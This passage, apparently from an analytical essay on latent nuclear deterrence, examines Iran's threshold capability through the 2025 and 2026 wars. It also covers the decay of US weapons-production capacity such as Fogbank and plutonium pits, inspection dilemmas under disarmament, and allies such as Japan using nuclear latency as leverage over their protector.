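Drell and Jeanloz hoped that their deep tunnels would solve this problem in a disarmed world, where an attacker would at first have only conventional bombs. Ford worried that conventional weapons might be enough to destroy the plants.

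The American strikes on Iran in 2025 were a partial test, because they used conventional bombs against underground sites. Brewer (2026) reports in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that much of Iran's most valuable uranium lay in tunnels too deep for American munitions. The enrichment plants, including the one inside a mountain at Fordow, suffered much more damage. This supports Drell and Jeanloz on storing material and Ford on protecting factories. Stored material can be sealed under rock, but a factory needs power, ventilation and entrances, and a shock can wreck its centrifuges even if the roof holds. Former nuclear powers would have better air defences than Iran had by then, so their factories might be better protected, but they would also have stronger enemies.

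### Iran's signals, October 2023 to June 2025

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 and then pursued a policy of hedging, putting most of its effort into enrichment. By the time Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. The IAEA estimated that it had about 128 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, whom Levite and Dalton quote, noted that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level.

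Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst on Iran, describes the country's deterrent as having three parts: the nuclear option, its missiles and drones, and a network of armed groups that included Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza and the Houthis in Yemen. In the first months of the war in Gaza, Iranian officials seemed pleased with all three. In November 2023 Iran sped its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent back up. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that the country had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and suggested that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

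The threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus on 1 April, and on 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the general in charge of guarding its nuclear sites warned that Israeli threats against them could lead Iran to revise its nuclear doctrine. Iran had often threatened to enrich more uranium if pressured, but Brewer finds that officials had not previously threatened to build a bomb if an enemy crossed certain lines. Fuhrmann calls this kind of threat deterrence by proliferation. Israel replied on 19 April with a small strike on air defences near a nuclear site, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

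If so, the belief did not last long. Over the next six months Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas and destroyed about two-thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel struck Iran's missile factories and destroyed its best air defence systems, which left the nuclear plants exposed. In December the Assad government fell in Syria, Iran's only allied state in the region.

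Iran made fewer public threats to build a bomb that autumn, when the danger of an attack was greater than in April. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to see the threats as more likely to provoke an attack than to prevent one. In October the head of the nuclear programme even stressed how long it would take Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Meanwhile, Iran secretly moved closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian computer modelling, metallurgical research and explosives work useful for a bomb. By July, American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Around the end of the year, Iran reportedly began looking into a cruder bomb that it could build faster. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent reached about 440 kilograms by June 2025, more than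 three times as much as in October 2023. This stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough by the IAEA's measure for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

### Two wars, and what they left

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and scientists it accused of working on a weapon. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and struck the tunnels at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after 12 days.

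The second war began in late February 2026 and was much larger. According to Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate*, the American and Israeli campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the senior military leadership, and hit energy and transport as well as nuclear and military sites. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Brewer writes that the campaign aimed to topple the government and wipe out Iran's conventional forces. He traces the war to Iran's weakness after the first one, widespread protests early in 2026, and worries that Iran was rebuilding its military. The second war is therefore less useful than the first as evidence about preventive attacks on nuclear capacity. Iran fought back much harder than it had in the first war, attacking American bases and energy plants around the Gulf and taking control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers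 carry the region's oil. Iran and the United States reached a temporary ceasefire in April.

In *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, written for the Institute for National Security Studies in Israel, Zimmt (2026) says Iran may still have the 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, larger amounts enriched to lower levels, at least several hundred advanced centrifuges, and scientists who know how to use them. Iran may also be able to turn uranium into metal, a necessary step towards a bomb. Between the two wars, it worked to restore part of its enrichment capacity at Fordow, which the bombs had not completely destroyed, and sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain.

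Nobody outside Iran can check most of this. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it had no information on the enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Grossi said in March that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. The plant that inspectors were to visit on 13 June 2025 may be there too, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency calling its lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

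The strikes caused this loss of knowledge, which a planner could easily forget to include in *K*. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly measured how much uranium Iran had. Afterwards, Israel and the United States had to rely on their spies to judge whether another strike was necessary and where to aim it. The strikes destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich, but they left the uranium it had enriched over several years somewhere under the rubble. A small hidden plant could enrich that uranium to weapons grade, since most of the work of separating the isotopes is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent.

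### Whether the capacity ever deterred anyone

Iran enriched uranium openly for almost twenty years before anyone bombed its plants. Its enemies had reasons to hold back besides its nuclear capacity, though supporters of latent deterrence could count those years as a success. According to Zimmt, Iranian leaders believed that Israel wanted to attack but lacked the means, while the United States had the means but didn't want another war in the Middle East. Many people also expected large-scale Iranian retaliation. According to an analysis for the Washington Institute, some predicted that an American attack would cause hundreds or even thousands of American casualties and start an all-out war. That fear came from Iran's missiles and armed allies, and would have existed without a nuclear program.

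Brewer finds better evidence that Iran's nuclear programme influenced the United States in the first months after October 2023. Washington declined to seek a censure of Iran by the IAEA's board in November 2023 and March 2024, and discouraged its European partners from seeking one. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and stirring up more fighting in the region. The United States also did not strike back at Iranian-backed groups until its forces had been attacked 19 times in ten days.

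The effect was limited. Iran was threatening to enrich more uranium, a much smaller threat than building a bomb, and the Biden administration already wanted to keep the region calm for other reasons. The administration stopped holding back when a drone attack killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and it supported a censure of Iran that June. Brewer is blunter about Israel, saying in the Texas National Security Review interview *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026) that Iran never had any success in deterring it.

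The hardest case for that verdict is October 2024, when Israel reportedly considered attacking Iran's nuclear plants and decided against it, even though Hezbollah and Hamas could no longer do much to protect Iran. Brewer thinks Israel held back because President Biden urged it to and it did not want to endanger American military aid. The best evidence for this is that Israel did attack the plants eight months later, when President Trump was willing to let it. But Brewer also says that the escalation Washington feared might have included Iran leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or building a bomb. To the extent that this fear lay behind Biden's advice, Iran's capacity helped to restrain Israel indirectly, even if it did not deter Israeli leaders themselves. Any such protection lasted only as long as the American president shared the fear.

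### Why it failed

Most explanations of the failure correspond to a term in the inequality. To use invented numbers, suppose that in late 2023 an Israeli planner put the chance of an Iranian bomb at 0.3 without a strike and 0.2 after one, and the downside of striking at 35. With the harm from a bomb again set at 100, the benefit of a strike was only 10, so the downside outweighed it. By June 2025, Iran's weapons research might have raised the chance without a strike to 0.5, while the defeat of its allies and the loss of its air defences cut the downside to 15. The benefit was then 30, enough to justify a strike. It is hard to single out one cause because neither change would have been enough alone. If only the downside had fallen, the planner would have weighed a benefit of 10 against a downside of 15, and if only the research had advanced, 30 against 35.

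People who think Iran showed too little restraint emphasise the research and the uranium. Brewer, however, judges that Iran met all three conditions of Fuhrmann's theory: known plants, high stakes and restraint. American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, so Iran had no programme that was unambiguously for weapons. On this reading, the theory wrongly predicted that deterrence would succeed.

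Iran did not meet Fuhrmann's condition, which he described in August 2026 as being able to reassure others that the country is not bent on arming. It was enriching to 60 percent, slowing an IAEA investigation into possible undeclared material, and secretly doing research whose main use was in a bomb. When Trump's own director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building a weapon, Trump said he didn't care and that he thought Iran was very close to having one. Fuhrmann's theory predicts that a threat merely to build a bomb will probably fail without visible restraint, and Iran made that kind of threat. The case is consistent with the theory but weakens it, because the theory now depends on what a rival believes about a state's intentions, which is much easier to judge after the rival has attacked.

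Brewer himself suggests that, close to the threshold, leaders may see little difference between a state that has the option to build a bomb and one that is building it. In War on the Rocks in 2024, Levite and Dalton described how a threshold state tries to benefit from its nuclear potential while claiming to stay within the rules. A nervous opponent can ignore the claim and respond to the potential. In a foreword to their 2026 paper, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, warns that the ambiguity of the threshold leaves intelligence officers and policymakers little room for error. An opponent afraid of missing a state's decision to build a bomb has a reason to attack before the state makes that decision.

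Some Iranians draw the opposite lesson, that their country was too slow. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb. The commentator Mostafa Najafi, who is close to the Revolutionary Guards, argues that the capacity to make nuclear weapons is no substitute for having them and may increase the risk of attack.

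A dash for a bomb in 2024 or 2025 would probably not have saved Iran. Zimmt estimates that on the eve of the first war Iran could have enriched its stock to weapons grade in less than two weeks but was still likely a few months from a bomb. Brewer thinks Israel's intelligence was good enough for Israel to be confident that it would learn of a dash and strike before Iran could finish. Khamenei seems to have held back because he feared such a strike. Starting in the 1990s, as Shamkhani would have preferred, would not have avoided the problem either, since Iran had no working enrichment plant then and would have been exposed for years while it built one.

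The timing of the attacks fits an explanation based on conventional weakness. Israel's strikes grew as Iran's allies, missiles and air defences declined, and they reached the nuclear plants last. Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, made a broader version of this case in a lecture in September 2025, which Zimmt summarises. He thinks successful nuclear deterrence requires:

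- leaders who can decide quickly and firmly
- conventional forces that can buy time to assemble a first bomb
- a willingness to bear the economic and diplomatic costs of building one
- allies who can shield the country from pressure, and no determined enemy nearby that is ready to strike at once
- intelligence about which actions would provoke an attack

Divsallar thinks Iran lacked these conditions. It had gradually built up the means to make a bomb but not the means to protect the months of work that remained. Its threats also became less effective the more it made them. By early 2025 Israel had crossed nearly all the specific red lines that Iranian officials had drawn, and Iran had not built a bomb. An enemy that has safely crossed several such lines will expect the next to be safe too.

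This explanation implies that latent deterrence adds rather little. A country whose army and allies can hold off its enemies for months may not need the threat of a bomb to deter them. The threat would still help against an enemy willing to fight a long war, because it makes winning more dangerous. But it would then supplement strong conventional forces, while Iran was increasingly using it to make up for weak ones.

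Brewer goes further and treats Iran as evidence against latency as a source of security. He finds that Iran became less safe over these two years as its nuclear capability grew, and he doubts that any country will see it as a model. But part of this correlation arose because Iran moved closer to a bomb in response to the growing danger. Iran is also a single case, a country with a determined enemy and collapsing allies, so it can't show what would happen to Japan or Germany.

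Iran's case shows that hedging has a dangerous stage, when a programme is advanced enough to frighten an enemy and exposed enough for the enemy to destroy it. A hedging state whose enemy controls the air will struggle to get through that stage, however carefully it behaves. A state with strong allies, or without an enemy willing to bomb it, may remain there for decades. Iran's weakness and its failure to reassure others together explain the attack of June 2025 better than any general flaw in latent deterrence, but many of the states most tempted to hedge would share the weakness that exposed Iran.

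### Iran's argument about the bomb

Open support for building a bomb has grown in Iran. In October 2024, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a change of defence doctrine, and in September 2025, after the first war, 71 members called for nuclear weapons. After the second war, the politician Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and should now build one. His argument is a problem for anyone planning another strike, because the threat of sanctions and war deters Iran less once both have happened.

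Opponents of a bomb point out that nuclear weapons do not prevent attacks. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten cases in which an enemy attacked a nuclear-armed state, among them Ukraine's attacks on Russia. Inkstick notes that America's enormous nuclear superiority neither stopped Iran from retaliating in the two wars nor made it give in. Zimmt replies to Naqdi that a bomb may still deter attacks that threaten a regime's survival, even if it doesn't deter smaller ones. After the war of 2026, many Iranian leaders are worried about the regime's survival.

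Others doubt that Iran could build enough bombs to matter. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a professor at the University of Tehran, thinks it would need at least thirty and would have to test ten. The commentator Davud Heshmati says it would need weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. Both standards seem too high, since North Korea gained much of its protection with less, but a first bomb would still be exposed to attack.

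A proposal that Iran leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and use doubt about its nuclear status as a deterrent has also met resistance. The reformist newspaper *Shargh* responded by citing Iraq, where doubt helped bring on the 2003 invasion, and Libya, which had to give up its secret programme. It added that Iran was too poor at catching spies to keep such a secret for long.

The wars also gave Iran's leaders an alternative to a latent nuclear deterrent. Mohsen Rezaei, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that the Strait of Hormuz was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Closing the strait harms the whole world economy, and Iran can do it on the first day of a war, when a latent nuclear deterrent is weakest, without first spending months building a weapon while Israeli intelligence watches.

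In August 2026 Zimmt judged that Iran had not settled whether to build a bomb. He allows that some officials who speak against the bomb may be covering for secret work, but thinks much of the disagreement is real. Divsallar expected Iran to keep its existing doctrine, but he said so before the second war and before the death of Khamenei, who had held that threshold status was enough. Khamenei's son may disagree. Zimmt advises Israel and the United States to convince Tehran that building a bomb would put the regime's survival at risk. That threat also needs an assurance that Iran will be left alone if it doesn't build one, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, although it had not built one.

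## Keeping the capacity to rebuild from decaying

A country can lose the capacity to build nuclear weapons because workers retire, plants fall out of use, and governments spend money on other things. For a disarmed power relying on a virtual arsenal, this could be as serious as an attack on its facilities and harder to notice, because an idle factory may become unusable years before anyone tries to use it.

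How much a country must keep depends on what it wants to rebuild. A crude bomb that threatens a city takes far less skill than a compact warhead that fits on a missile and can destroy a buried bunker. One American weapons expert asked Ford whether the aim was to rebuild an F-22 fighter "or just a biplane". Even a crude bomb requires a tested design and practised workers, as well as material, plants and aircraft that an attacker might bomb. Some ingredients also decay, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that many modern warheads use to increase their yield. Half of any stock of tritium is gone in about twelve years. Delivery is probably the easiest part to maintain, since an air force can keep some aircraft equipped for nuclear bombs and train pilots to drop them.

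All this needs steady funding, even with a smaller arsenal. After President George H. W. Bush cut American forces in 1991, weapons production fell by about half, but the size and cost of the weapons complex hardly changed, because most of the money goes to keeping the plants open, however few weapons they make. Peter Wilson of RAND expected funding to become even harder to secure if abolition succeeded, because politicians would lose interest in a danger they could no longer see.

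### Skill that is not in the documents

Weapons work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. A machinist may hear that a cut is going wrong without being able to explain how. American weapons designers told Ford that their craft is partly an art, which older staff pass on through something like an apprenticeship. Apprentices need something to work on, so when production stops, the skill lasts only as long as the people who already have it. By the late 1990s, about 60 percent of the weapons designers at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico were between 50 and 65.

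The capacity to rebuild would decay at different rates in different countries. Some disarmament advocates like the idea that the nuclear powers might one day forget how to rearm, but one country could forget years before its rival, which would create the dangers that come with unequal rebuilding speeds.

### The American hedge

For three decades the United States has planned to let factories take the place of some of its warheads, though it has never tried to rely on factories alone. Under the "lead and hedge" approach of the Clinton administration's 1994 nuclear policy review, the country would lead in reducing deployed weapons and hedge by storing many of the warheads it withdrew and keeping missiles and bombers that could take them back. The George W. Bush administration wanted to depend less on stored warheads and more on a "responsive infrastructure" of laboratories and plants that could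 make new ones. Barack Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review likewise expected that the government could keep fewer warheads in reserve as it restored its plants.

Stored warheads backed up deployed ones, and production capacity was meant to replace the stored warheads in that role. The Bush administration added the sensible condition that the United States keep an adequate reserve until its responsive infrastructure worked. As of 2026, that infrastructure does not yet work as intended.

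### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled all of the production line except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress, describes what followed. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The agency planned to open a new plant by March 2005, spend two years relearning the process, and finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007. The plant, the first new manufacturing facility in 30 years at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, opened about a year late. In March 2007 the NNSA found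 problems with the finished material, and despite an emergency effort, the first warhead was a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

The cause turned out to be a missing impurity. According to Ford, the old process had accidentally introduced one that improved the material, and the cleaner modern process left it out. Workers now add it on purpose. Since the original makers apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered, better records might not have saved their successors much trouble.

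The NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the difficulty to building a new production line from scratch, though it conceded that retirements had complicated the task. The Center, a Washington group that favours arms reductions, argued that the audit revealed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO did find plenty of bad management. For example, the NNSA stopped funding work at the pilot plant in 2003 because other programmes came first. But good management would have saved only about a year. The original plan already allowed roughly seven years from the start of the programme to the first warhead, even though the country still had the old warheads to examine.

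A stockpile can hide this kind of lapse for a long time. For two decades the United States relied on a limited supply of "binary" alloy, which forms the cases around essential parts of its warheads. In November 2026 the NNSA approved Y-12 to make it again, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

### Plutonium pits

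A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits in large numbers until 1989, when it closed because of severe contamination, halfway through the production run for the W88 warhead. Los Alamos produced its first replacement in 2003, using cast plutonium, which is slightly weaker than the wrought plutonium Rocky Flats had used. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so scientists had to establish by other means that the new pits would work, and the first one did not pass the NNSA's quality review until 2007. One expert asked Ford about longer gaps: "Could we do it after 20? Fifty?" Los Alamos then made 31 pits by 2011, as Liang (2026) recounts in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

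Congress has since required the NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year, with a target date of 2030. The plan is for Los Alamos to make 30 of them and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina to make 50. The law also required Los Alamos to make 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification.

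The NNSA's own schedule suggests that it is behind. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) describes a strategy for reaching 30 pits a year at Los Alamos by December 2028, more than two years after the end of fiscal 2026. Officials have recently set higher targets. A February 2026 memo set an objective of 60 a year by the end of 2028, according to Liang's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026). In August the head of the NNSA spoke of 100 pits by December 2028, according to Salem's *Williams* (2026). The energy secretary had earlier described 100 as a cumulative total for the administration.

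Savannah River cannot help make pits by 2030 unless its schedule improves greatly. GAO reported that the plant might cost more than $22 billion, up from an early estimate of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion, and that officials thought even its September 2035 completion date might slip. In October the NNSA set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Without Savannah River, Los Alamos would have to make 80 pits in 2030, more than twice its total between 2007 and 2011. Other plants have similar troubles. The replacement for a uranium-processing building that dates from 1945 will not be fully operational until 2034.

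In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the NNSA of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, concluded in March 2026 that the existing pits are ageing slowly and that the changes do not call their present performance into question. These findings weaken the case for haste, but JASON also encouraged the NNSA to go on establishing production in case problems appear later.

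### What a country could rebuild in weeks

Rebuilding in an emergency would be easier than the American experience suggests. The NNSA was copying exacting designs, without nuclear tests, under modern safety and environmental rules. A government in an emergency could waive some of those rules and accept a simpler weapon. Experts told Ford that France tested a simplified warhead in the 1990s partly because it would be easier to manufacture and maintain without further tests.

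Even so, a plant that makes 80 pits a year makes about six in four weeks and would need twelve and a half years to make 1,000. Mazarr and RAND assumed that rebuilding would take days or weeks for a few dozen weapons and months for many hundreds. Those times are therefore plausible only for countries that keep finished parts or have far larger factories than the United States is now struggling to build.

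Storing finished parts is the more practical choice. The United States has thousands of old pits in storage, and JASON estimated in 2006 that most types would last at least a century, outlasting the careers of several generations of people who know how to make them. But a country that stores pits has given up much less of its arsenal than one with only plutonium and an idle factory. If a treaty required former nuclear powers to melt down their pits, a country's promise to rebuild in weeks would be hard to believe unless it had kept a large and practised workforce.

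### Uploading after New START

The fastest form of reconstitution is uploading, which means returning stored warheads to missiles and bombers that have room for them. Suppose a submarine carries 20 missiles with four warheads each, and each missile has room for eight. The navy can increase the submarine's load from 80 warheads to 160 without manufacturing anything.

Until it expired on 5 February 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but let both keep spare room on their missiles. *Requiem for Nuclear Arms Control*, a post on the American economics and politics blog Naked Capitalism, argues that uploading (adding warheads to existing missiles) is now the main route to larger deployed forces, and that the United States has the most room on its submarines. Extra warheads inside a missile are harder to see than new submarines or missile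 fields, which take decades to build, so each side may assume that the other has loaded as many as will fit.

The treaty's expiry removed the legal limit, but much of the monitoring had already ended. Until 2020, inspectors could visit to check how many warheads a particular missile carried. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

Uploading also uses up the hedge, because every warhead put back on a missile leaves one fewer in reserve, and the United States can't yet replace it at any useful speed. A government that uploaded everything would look stronger for a while, but it would have few warheads left to respond if one type proved defective or if Russia or China built up further.

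### Inspecting a permitted capacity

Inspectors in a world of virtual arsenals would have two conflicting jobs. They would have to confirm that each country's permitted capacity exists, since a rebuilding plant that doesn't work deters nobody, and that the country has not used it. The first job requires a good deal of openness, so a government that treats its pit output as secret, as the American government does, would have to choose between secrecy and a believable threat.

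The permitted speed of rebuilding matters for the second job. Suppose every country needs *r* weeks to make its first weapon, and inspectors take *d* weeks to recognise that one of them has started. The others then have *r* − *d* weeks of warning before the first bomb is ready. If *d* is three weeks, a rebuilding time of 26 weeks gives them 23 weeks of warning, and a rebuilding time of four weeks gives them one. If rebuilding takes two weeks, they find out a week after the bomb is ready. If they start their own work when they discover the violation, the cheater has a three-week head start and so a three-week monopoly in every case. Faster rebuilding doesn't lengthen the monopoly, but it leaves other governments less time to try diplomacy, sanctions or conventional force before a bomb exists. Being able to rebuild quickly is still an advantage against a country that has hidden a bomb since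 before the treaty.

Much of what maintains a capacity to rebuild also looks like cheating. Ford lists stocks of ready-made components, dispersed or concealed plants, aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, and rehearsals. Inspectors would also need their own weapons experts to recognise a violation. The consultants of 1946 accepted this and wanted their international authority to do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know at least as much as any government. Ford fears a vicious circle in which countries that doubt the inspections make more preparations to rebuild, which make the inspections harder to trust.

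### Practice that looks like breakout

The case for regular practice is strong, because skills have faded even in countries with plenty of weapons. In 2007 an American bomber crew flew for several hours without knowing that their cruise missiles had nuclear warheads, and Air Force investigators blamed a loss of attention to nuclear work since 1991. Britain has tried to preserve skills at its weapons establishment by stretching projects into long, slow production runs so that staff always have work. Ford found that American designers openly envied this arrangement.

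But the British practise on real warheads, which a disarmed country could not have. A treaty might instead let each former nuclear power cast a few pits a year in front of inspectors and then melt them down. Workers would keep one of the hardest skills, and inspectors could weigh the plutonium before and after. The objection is that the plant would do exactly what a cheater's plant does until the pits were melted down, so a government could cheat by keeping the last batch.

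How serious that is depends on how much else the country has ready. If it also has the other components and a crew that rehearses assembly, a few stolen pits could become weapons within days. If the remaining work would take many months, inspectors could miss the first batch and still raise the alarm in time. Under a slower scheme, the country could also suspend practice runs during a crisis to avoid a false alarm, since people who cast pits every year will not forget how in a few months.

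## Using the option to build as leverage over an ally

A state under another country's nuclear protection can use its option to build a bomb as leverage over its protector as well as its enemies. The protector usually doesn't want its ally to have nuclear weapons, so the ally can hint that it might build them to get firmer promises of defence, more troops or a say in nuclear planning. This is mostly compellence, because the ally wants its protector to do something new.

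North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and within days the policy chief of Japan's ruling party said that Japan should discuss whether to have its own. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, flew to Tokyo and declared that the United States would meet the full range of its commitments to defend Japan.

### Why a protector pays

Dwight Eisenhower thought that West Germany's potential to build a bomb helped to restrain the Soviet Union, but nearly all other American leaders have opposed allies getting nuclear weapons. *Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe, 2024) gives three reasons for their opposition. First, a nuclear-armed ally may drag its protector into a war. Kennedy's officials feared that West Germany would push harder for reunification if it had the bomb, and so provoke a crisis with Moscow. Second, a small arsenal is easy to destroy, so its owner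 may feel pressure to fire early. Third, once one ally has the bomb, it is harder to refuse the next.

According to a report by the Asan Institute and CSIS, research institutes in Seoul and Washington, the American security guarantee to South Korea is meant both to deter the North and to give the South an alternative to its own nuclear arsenal.

The protector can also refuse, or threaten the ally in return. West Germany wanted a share of control over NATO's nuclear forces in the 1960s, when its industry was developing the means to separate plutonium. The United States refused, but gave West Germany a permanent seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, where members exchange information and coordinate plans.

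### Three kinds of hedging

The political scientist Vipin Narang classified the ways states approach the bomb in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) and later in a book, *Seeking the Bomb*. Narang distinguishes three kinds of hedger, as Shaw (2022) explains in a review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*.

A *technical hedger* faces no acute threat. It develops useful technology and leaves open what might make it move closer to a nuclear weapon. Brazil, which enriches uranium but has no enemy likely to invade it, fits this description.

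An *insurance hedger* faces an acute threat, but a great power has formally promised to protect it. The hedger lets others know that it will build a bomb if that promise fails. Narang's examples are Japan and West Germany.

A *hard hedger* faces such a threat without a protector, and holds back because its politicians can't agree to build nuclear weapons. Sweden in the late 1950s is an example. It was neutral, close to the Soviet Union and divided over the bomb. In 1958 the CIA judged that Sweden was one of only three countries without nuclear weapons that could have them within five years.

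A technical hedger that gains a new enemy can become an insurance hedger if it has a protector, or a hard hedger if it doesn't. An insurance hedger becomes a hard hedger if its alliance collapses, and a hard hedger starts building a bomb once its politicians agree on having one.

Of the three kinds of hedger, only the insurance hedger has a protector to pressure. The NDU Press (2024) review of the book calls this pressure "reverse leverage." Narang finds that Japanese leaders of all parties have hinted at building a bomb whenever their country's surroundings became more dangerous, and that the United States has responded each time by reaffirming its protection. But Shaw highlights an unsettled question that Narang raises, whether Japan also lacks the domestic agreement it would need to build one. If it does, the United States has been reaffirming its protection to secure restraint that it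 would have had anyway.

### Too little capacity, and too much

Tristan Volpe argues in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) and his later book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state's bargaining power over its protector is greatest at a middle level of nuclear capacity, around the point where it becomes able to produce bomb material. Below that level, the protector doesn't believe the state's threat to build a bomb, while well above it, the protector doesn't believe its promise to stop.

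The inequality for deterrence can be adapted to show this. Let *t* be the chance that the ally builds a bomb if the protector refuses its demand, *r* the chance that it builds one even if the protector agrees, and *H* the harm its bomb would do to the protector. A concession that costs *G* is worth making when

*G* < (*t* − *r*)*H*.

With *H* set at 100, some invented numbers produce Volpe's pattern.

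| Ally's capacity | *t* | *r* | Most the protector should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Able to make bomb material | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Close to a bomb | 0.80 | 0.65 | 15 |

Volpe gives two reasons why *r* rises as a programme advances. The state has more to dismantle before anyone will believe it has stopped, and more scientists, officers and companies at home have a stake in continuing it. His cases include adversaries of the United States as well as allies. In the early 1990s North Korea could offer to freeze its plutonium programme before it had produced much, and in 1994 it got a deal that included energy supplies. By the later 2000s it had produced a lot of plutonium and was much less willing to stop.

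Iran did reach a deal in 2015, when its programme was already advanced, but it had to make large concessions. It removed almost two-thirds of its working centrifuges, gave up most of its low-enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor. Ali Khamenei also had to intervene to protect his negotiators from critics at home.

### Japan's campaign for Okinawa

Japan is the ally that Volpe (2015) examines most fully in *Proliferation Persuasion*. It tried twice to use a nuclear threat to recover islands that the United States had held since the Second World War, including Okinawa, the site of an important American base. Volpe compares the two attempts using American intelligence reports and records of summit meetings.

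The first began in 1957, when Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi asked for the islands and a new security treaty. A former prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, argued for Japanese nuclear weapons, and Kishi told his cabinet that such weapons would be acceptable within the limits of self-defence. But Japan had started its civil nuclear programme only the year before, with American help, and had no way to make bomb material. The United States could have crippled the programme by cutting off supplies. Volpe found no public evidence that the Eisenhower administration worried about a Japanese bomb during the talks. In the 1960 treaty, the United States explicitly promised to defend Japan, but it kept the islands.

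Eisaku Sato became prime minister in November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test. By then Japan had thousands of trained nuclear physicists and engineers, and in June it had decided to acquire a reprocessing plant based on a French design. According to a State Department paper that December, Japan could build a nuclear force probably comparable to any except the American and Soviet ones. Foreign suppliers could no longer be sure of preventing Japan from building a bomb, though they could still punish it for doing so.

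Sato had to alarm the Americans without provoking that punishment or damaging the alliance. The Chinese test gave him a reason to raise the subject, and he said it was now "only common sense" for Japan to have nuclear weapons. In January 1965 he made a veiled threat to President Lyndon Johnson and linked it to the islands. He did not promise restraint in return, and Johnson conceded nothing.

American officials wanted Japan to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty and so promise not to build nuclear weapons. Japanese leaders held back, hinting that they might keep the option to build them. Japan signed in 1970, after the United States had agreed to return Okinawa and strengthen its security commitments. The United States returned Okinawa in 1972, and Japan ratified the treaty in 1976.

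The comparison is useful because Japan's demands were much the same both times, while its capacity had changed. But other things had changed too. Japan's economy was growing by about 10 percent a year, and many Japanese found the occupation of the islands intolerable, so an American government might have returned Okinawa simply to save the alliance. Volpe concedes that the Japanese often linked the bomb to their demands with "a diplomatic wink", which makes the link's influence hard to measure.

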